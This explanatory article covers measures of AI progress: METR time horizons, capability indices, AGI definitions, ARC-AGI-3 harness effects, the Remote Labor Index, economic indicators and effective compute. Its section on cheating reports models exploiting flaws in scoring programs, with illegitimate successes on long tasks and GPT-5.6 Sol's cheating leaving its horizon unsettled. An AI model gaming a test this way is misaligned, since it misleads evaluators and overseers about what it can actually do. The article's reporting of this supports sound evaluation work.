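Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With β this low, doubling task length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the model's predicted chance of success only from 50% to 40%. But its chance of success also rises slowly as tasks get shorter, reaching only about 82% at one hour and 95% at about five minutes.

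The curve is this shallow partly because a task's length only roughly indicates how difficult it is for a model. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and much less the chance variation between attempts.

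Occasional failures on very easy tasks also make the curve shallower. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Fitting other reasonable curves reduces recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The real gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is therefore probably smaller than in METR's main figures.

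### Time horizons from 2025 to late 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Some estimates changed substantially, with GPT-5's horizon rising from 138 minutes to 214 and an early GPT-4's falling from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer ones rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The two versions cover largely the same models, and METR attributes the changes in their horizons mainly to the new set of tasks and to random noise. METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so the lengths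 of the other 26 are estimates.

METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, which reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's corrected data:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
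| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

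The intervals for the 50% horizon are wide enough that the order of several models is uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. Mythos Preview's estimate is already above this limit, so it is stronger evidence that the model's horizon is long than of its exact length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the expanded task set nearly saturated. Time horizons can saturate like other benchmarks because any fixed set of tasks has a longest one, although they were meant to avoid this problem.

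These intervals leave out errors in the human times. METR found that 80% of timed attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths were within a factor of four. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates how such errors affect the results. If the people METR timed were systematically slower or faster than typical professionals by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not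 check.

In November 2026, METR published results from new tests of public models on much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is more than three times Opus 4.6's horizon.

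### The tilt toward software and mathematics

Both measures depend heavily on subjects where a computer can check the answer. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The ECI draws on a wider range of benchmarks, but its ranking depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for some subjects, scaled so that a mathematics score of 170 means the model does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 170. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A version of the index with more software benchmarks and fewer mathematical ones might have put Fable 5.1 first overall.

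Defenders of a single score can reply that the abilities tend to rise together. The formula behind the ECI gives each model only one capability number, yet it explains on average 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which come from different tasks. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate of 129 days.

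METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differ greatly between fields, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The tilt therefore matters less for judging how fast AI is improving than for judging how much human work it can do. The agreement between the measures also gives no evidence about abilities that neither includes.

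### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and unwritten knowledge. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's results online often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate a day of an experienced employee's work. It compares its times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project.

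On a small set of real changes to METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

Kwa and colleagues also scored their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, they had improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This supports using the time horizon to track the rate of progress, although even the messier tasks were much tidier than most jobs.

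METR's November 2026 tests included work that calls for more judgment than coding does, and the results were less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result when it gave six models some of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

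Tidy tasks can also make models look less capable than they are. Planned Obsolescence cites AI agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, with some flaws, from very precise specifications. These projects would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured horizons. A single horizon seems to understate what AI can do on large, precisely specified projects and overstate what it can do on work that depends on judgment.

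### Training for the test, and cheating

Epoch AI acknowledges that training aimed at known benchmarks can inflate ECI scores, and sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively than others. Its data also contain some odd results. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model, and the much larger Falcon-40B both have an ECI of about 104, but Qwen scored 66% on GSM8K and Falcon scored 25%. It is unclear from the scores alone whether Qwen's developers trained it on questions much like those in GSM8K or it is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level.

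An index that combines many benchmarks is harder to inflate, since a developer would have to train for most of them to change it much. Epoch AI also runs some benchmarks itself, because developers may publish only their best results. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, to just over seven hours. Most of that difference comes from a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar tasks elsewhere, so METR suspects that these few tasks have too much influence on the estimate.

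A model can also cheat during the test, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Metavert reports METR's finding that, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes were illegitimate. The problem became so severe with GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) could not settle on a figure:

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|
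| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours (5–40) |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to measure useful work, but this may understate what the model could do without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts removes most of the evidence about long tasks, which is why the interval becomes so wide. Making tasks harder to cheat on would help, but a more capable model is also likely to find more ways to cheat.

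### Best-case scores and reliability

Most benchmarks measure whether a model can answer hard questions, but METR finds that models occasionally fail even tasks that should be very easy. A score from a single try at each question also does not show which correct answers the model could repeat.

Suppose a model always gets 80 out of 100 questions right and has a 90% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. On a single try, it scores 98% on average. If a question counts only when the model gets it right five times in a row, the average falls to about 92%, since 0.9^5 is about 0.59, and the failure rate rises from 2% to about 8%. METR's repeated attempts at each task record this kind of inconsistency, but a 50% horizon combines the attempts into one number.

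Some uses of AI need more reliability than others. A mathematician who can check a proof by computer needs the model to find it only once, so a best-case score is a fair guide. An agent that has to get twenty steps right in a row, each with a 97% chance of success, will finish without a mistake only 54% of the time if errors are independent and it cannot correct them. For work like this, a 99% time horizon would be more informative than the usual 50% one. METR does not publish one, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and even a few faulty tasks could badly distort the result.

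## Comparison with people: mental faculties and paid work

A capability index compares models with one another, so it can show which is ahead but not how far any of them is from human level. Some researchers therefore compare AI with people directly. Some test it on the mental faculties that psychologists test in people, such as memory and reasoning. Others give it work that people do for pay and check whether a customer would accept the result.

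### Ten faculties with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. Its list of ten abilities is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

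| Faculty | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test memory storage, for example, a tester might ask the model to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Both models scored zero on this faculty because they had to start afresh in every conversation. Developers partly make up for the weakness by giving models very long inputs, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect this to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

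GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, but a third of that gain comes from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. A developer can add hearing only once, and the memory score did not change. Extending the trend would therefore be a poor way to predict when a model will reach 100.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the faculties equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Their choices within each faculty also affect the score. Transcribing speech earns 4 points, as many as logical deduction and understanding other people's thoughts combined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory specifies the faculties but not their weights or how to combine them, so whoever applies the definition has to choose both.

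### Penalising weak faculties

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A model could score 90 with no long-term memory at all, and Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that it would be badly impaired. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the scores. If a model scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ on *n* faculties, each out of 100, its generalised mean is

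*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

The exponent *p* determines how much high scores can make up for low ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which one low score can greatly reduce. Fourati's final measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

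Suppose a model scores 90 on nine faculties and 10 on the tenth. Then

ordinary average = (9 × 90 + 10)/10 = 82,

geometric mean = (90^9 × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 72,

harmonic mean = 10/(9/90 + 1/10) = 50.

Fourati's measure gives this model about 70. A model that scored 82 on every faculty would get 82 on all four measures.

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
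| Nine faculties at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 70 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the 57 in Hendrycks and his co-authors' table.)

The formula also affects which improvements raise the overall score most. If the invented model's weakest score rose from 10 to 20, its ordinary average would rise by one point, but its harmonic mean would rise from 50 to 67.

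GPT-5's low score depends partly on how the formula treats zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of a full score. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would more than double, from 16 to about 39, even though no existing test could distinguish a model with 1% of a person's memory from one with a millionth of it.

Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support because the percentages come from different tests and have no common unit.

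A harsh penalty makes sense only for faculties that nothing else can replace. A deaf adult would lose most of the 10 points for hearing and speech, and a score of zero there would bring the harmonic mean close to zero, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. A person who could form no new memories would struggle in almost any job, yet both formulas treat the two cases alike.

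### Reporting a profile instead

Google DeepMind's framework gives no total score, so it needs no formula for one. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation of speech and other outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. They would rank a system against people on each of the ten separately, because they expect a serious weakness in even one faculty, which a total could hide, to leave the system unable to do some things that most people can.

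The people in the comparison would be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The tasks would be private, so developers could not train on them, and an independent organisation would check the results.

A system that beat the median person on all ten faculties would be more well-rounded than most people. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in the others, so the true share is larger, but it is still well below half.

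The paper profiles only imaginary systems, and good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are still scarce. A profile also cannot show whether a model that improved in reasoning but got worse in memory has made progress overall unless someone decides how much each faculty counts.

Modern AI systems combine a model with tools, instructions and other software, and outsiders often cannot separate these parts. Burnell and his co-authors also recommend testing the whole system, though this can make a test measure the wrong ability. For example, if a system looks up a historical date online, a test meant to measure its memory measures its ability to search instead.

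### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun, perhaps with this model. Days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived, his second such announcement of the year according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and had 400,000 more on the way.

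According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test. The paper compares Astra's results with many of the tests researchers have proposed, some of which are below.

| Test | Kind of task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzle games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
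| OSWorld 2.0 | Work in ordinary computer programs | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level academic questions | 57.2% |

The percentages are not comparable, because a full score means something different on each test. Very few people could solve even one FrontierMath problem, while many use computer programs competently every day. AGI Society also notes that nobody had tested Astra on several other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence, and it warns against combining the achievements of different systems. In the same week, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified.

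Experts who have thought about AGI for years also disagree, mostly because they mean different things by it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. He distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is, so he counts early language models as general even though they were not very good, and a pocket calculator as narrow even though it is superhuman. Joscha Bach, another researcher, expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text than today's models need. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

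Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

Brockman's evidence included ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games with no instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The foundation therefore scores systems by how many actions they need compared with people. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public played the games. The standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

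Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest part of a game's record when the record grew too long.

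Bigio and Sanders changed the software so that it kept the reasoning and summarised long records. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

Astra's results show the same effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features:

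| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the memory features and no extra reasoning than at maximum effort without them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%.

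Both set-ups are reasonable. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The version with memory is closer to how customers use the model and to the conditions in which people played, since people do not have to forget their reasoning after each move. For measuring what the whole system can do, as Burnell and his co-authors recommend, 99.9% is the better figure.

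The comparison also depends on which people Astra is measured against. With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But that standard leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% comes from a different set of games, but it suggests that Astra may beat the average person even with the standard harness.

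ARC Prize regards Astra as a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI. The games lack the complexity of real life because their rules are fixed and each has a definite goal.

### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects have customers, deadlines and files in awkward formats, so they are closer to real life than puzzle games. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

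In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 out of 240. Thirteen months later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, or about 99. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold, while the failure rate fell by 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. Which of these changes matters depends on whether a person wants to know how much work AI can take over or how much still needs people.

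GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in Anthropic's table. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and on this evidence Astra fell well short. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but its older model, Opus 5.5, did no better in the same table.

The index counts projects equally, although prices differ greatly. The average project cost about $630 and the median $200, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money. If agents succeed mainly on the cheaper projects, they can do far less than 41% of the work by value. The index also excludes projects that require talking with the client, which many freelancers do every day.

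In another way the standard is very high, because the human result on each project comes from a specialist. Hardly anyone could design a building, animate a film and program a game, and an average adult would probably score close to zero. A score of 100% would therefore be far beyond what one person can do, and a model could match a well-educated adult in every mental faculty long before reaching it. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction when they say their definition concerns human-level AI and not "economy-level AI".

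### Revenue, jobs and productivity

Some people prefer to measure AI progress by its economic effects instead of by tests. Their main argument is that everyone understands economic measures. Most people know what a fall in wages or a rise in output per hour of work means, but few could say how a 20-point rise in a capability index would affect them. Prices also show how much buyers value each kind of work, so nobody has to choose weights for mental faculties. And if AI does transform the world, it will probably change the economy in the process.

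However, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. Looking after one's own parents, for example, earns nothing. Products can also make a lot of money without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

The economic signs in 2026 are mixed, but the combined quarterly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew more than fivefold in a year. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue almost tripled over the year.

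Employment has changed much less. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and named AI as a possible cause. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023. But Goldman estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the trend, so AI may have created more jobs so far than companies say it has destroyed.

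The effect on productivity is smaller still. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Furman also estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but this increase reflects investment in AI and would have occurred even if the finished data centres produced nothing useful.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus worked out what the statistics should look like if computers were about to cause an economic singularity, meaning growth that keeps accelerating. His tests are in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), and some of them concern what people buy. An economy's growth is roughly the average growth of its parts, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose services produced by AI grow 30% a year and everything else grows 1%. If AI services make up 5% of spending,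 the economy grows by

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 2.5%,

but if they make up half, it grows by 15.5%. Fast progress in one part of the economy therefore speeds up the whole only if that part's share of spending rises. That happens if people respond to falling prices by buying so much more that they spend more in total. If they do not, the slow parts of the economy take up a growing share and hold back overall growth.

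Other tests concern production. If machines can easily replace workers, the share of income going to owners of capital should rise towards 100%, and productivity should grow faster and faster. Nordhaus found that most of the tests failed. Where a trend pointed towards a singularity, reaching it would have taken about a century.

His data came from before the present boom. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue is now equivalent to roughly 0.3% of US output, although some of that revenue comes from abroad. That share is too small to affect overall economic growth much. Two more years of fivefold growth would raise it to about 8%, large enough for the effect to be obvious. But revenue growth may already be slowing. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months.

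### When adoption lags behind ability

Economic measures are usually criticized for coming too late. Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories got most of their productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. Owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors before the motors helped much. If companies take even a year to adopt AI, employment figures from late 2026 reflect what agents could do in late 2025, when they could complete 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

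Defenders of economic measures can reply that slow adoption often reflects missing ability. A company may turn down an AI system because it makes unpredictable mistakes or cannot learn how the company works, and a human-level system would have neither problem. Such a system could also help with its own adoption by redesigning the work and training the staff. The delay also matters to anyone who wants to know when AI will change people's lives. The Remote Labor Index offers a compromise, because it measures how well AI systems do paid work, whether or not anyone has adopted them.

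The reply is weaker when an ability can have large effects without wide adoption. A criminal can use a model to attack computer networks on the day it is released. AI companies can use a new model for their own research even before release, so AI could speed up its own development well before the employment figures change.

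## Can the effects of hardware, spending and algorithms be told apart?

To find out whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, researchers must work out how much of its recent progress had other causes, such as larger budgets and faster chips. Many of them start from effective compute, which multiplies the causes together:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency.

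The first two factors together give training compute. Hernandez and Brown recommended combining measures of hardware and algorithms in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), since the two had improved at similar rates in several fields. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(effective compute) = log(spending) + log(price-performance) + log(algorithmic efficiency).

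Each term has a weight of one, so a tenfold gain in any factor adds one order of magnitude and nobody has to choose the weights. The rising cost of training leading models adds 0.54 orders of magnitude a year, and cheaper computation adds 0.17. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency include 1.6-fold, threefold and tenfold. Algorithms account for 22% of the growth at the first rate, 40% at the second and 58% at the third.

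The estimates vary so much partly because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to productivity, which economists measure as the growth in output left over after accounting for more workers and capital. AI researchers similarly estimate how much capability should have risen from training compute alone, and attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. That remainder also includes the effects of better data, measurement errors and any mistake in the formula.

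The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and that one factor can replace another, so a developer with a tenth of the budget can fully compensate by using methods ten times as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In a simple version, capability equals the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If both start equal and rise tenfold, capability rises tenfold, but neither increase alone would have raised it, so it would be meaningless to say that algorithms caused half of the progress.

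### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests the first assumption. Hans Gundlach and six colleagues started from the 2024 estimate by Ho and others that language-model methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. A Transformer with all of them was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes the team had not tested brought the total gain to only about 76-fold.

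Gundlach and his colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, and it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. By contrast, the refinements made to the Transformer in later years barely changed how fast it improved with scale.

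Extrapolating to 2023 levels of training compute, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives the 352-fold gain from the Transformer described earlier and a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For someone training a model with only 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain implied by Moore's law.

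If algorithmic gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Suppose a developer keeps the same modern Transformer design for years while increasing training compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. The design is a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Gundlach and his colleagues calculate that the developer's efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The 63% comes entirely from using an old design at a larger scale. At these rates, each tenfold rise in compute slightly more than doubles the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

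Studies of published models cannot easily separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Ho's 2024 study used the passage of time as a proxy for better methods, but compute budgets also rose steadily over time. Some of the apparent progress from new methods could therefore be old methods working better with more compute. If so, a shortage of chips or power would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

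The exact multipliers are uncertain. The fitted curves start at 10^16 FLOP, six orders of magnitude below the 2023 level, and the result is sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with scale, which few people have studied. Better settings might make large LSTMs more competitive, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the team varies the difference in slope by 25%. The experiments did not test training data or any method from after 2023, and the total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. But the Transformer's growing advantage is visible within the range the team tested, so it doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

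### How labour and compute combine in research

Compute also affects algorithms through research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt's model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats the pace of software progress as proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

The exponents are elasticities, so 1% more labour raises the pace by about 0.55%. Labour includes help from AI. A fourfold gain in labour means that the company does as well as it would without AI if its staff worked four times as fast. This is worth more than hiring four times as many people, because a larger staff would have to spend more time coordinating.

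Suppose AI multiplies labour by 4 while research compute doubles. The pace of progress rises by a factor of

4^0.55 × 2^0.45 ≈ 2.14 × 1.37 ≈ 2.9.

Labour's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale is

0.55 log 4 / (0.55 log 4 + 0.45 log 2) ≈ 71%.

Labour's share depends heavily on the exponents. If they were 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute, the pace would still rise about 2.5-fold, but labour's share would fall to 46%.

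The model also assumes that labour can make up for a shortage of compute, though with diminishing returns. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of both, the pace would only double in this example, and two-thirds of the extra labour would be wasted. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts about whether AI that improves AI would cause runaway progress. One reason for doubt is that companies cannot increase compute as easily as they can improve software.

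### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up research at a leading company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, with effort equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for analysing data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's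 internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, telling METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material, so outsiders know that METR had stronger evidence than it could publish. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

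The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

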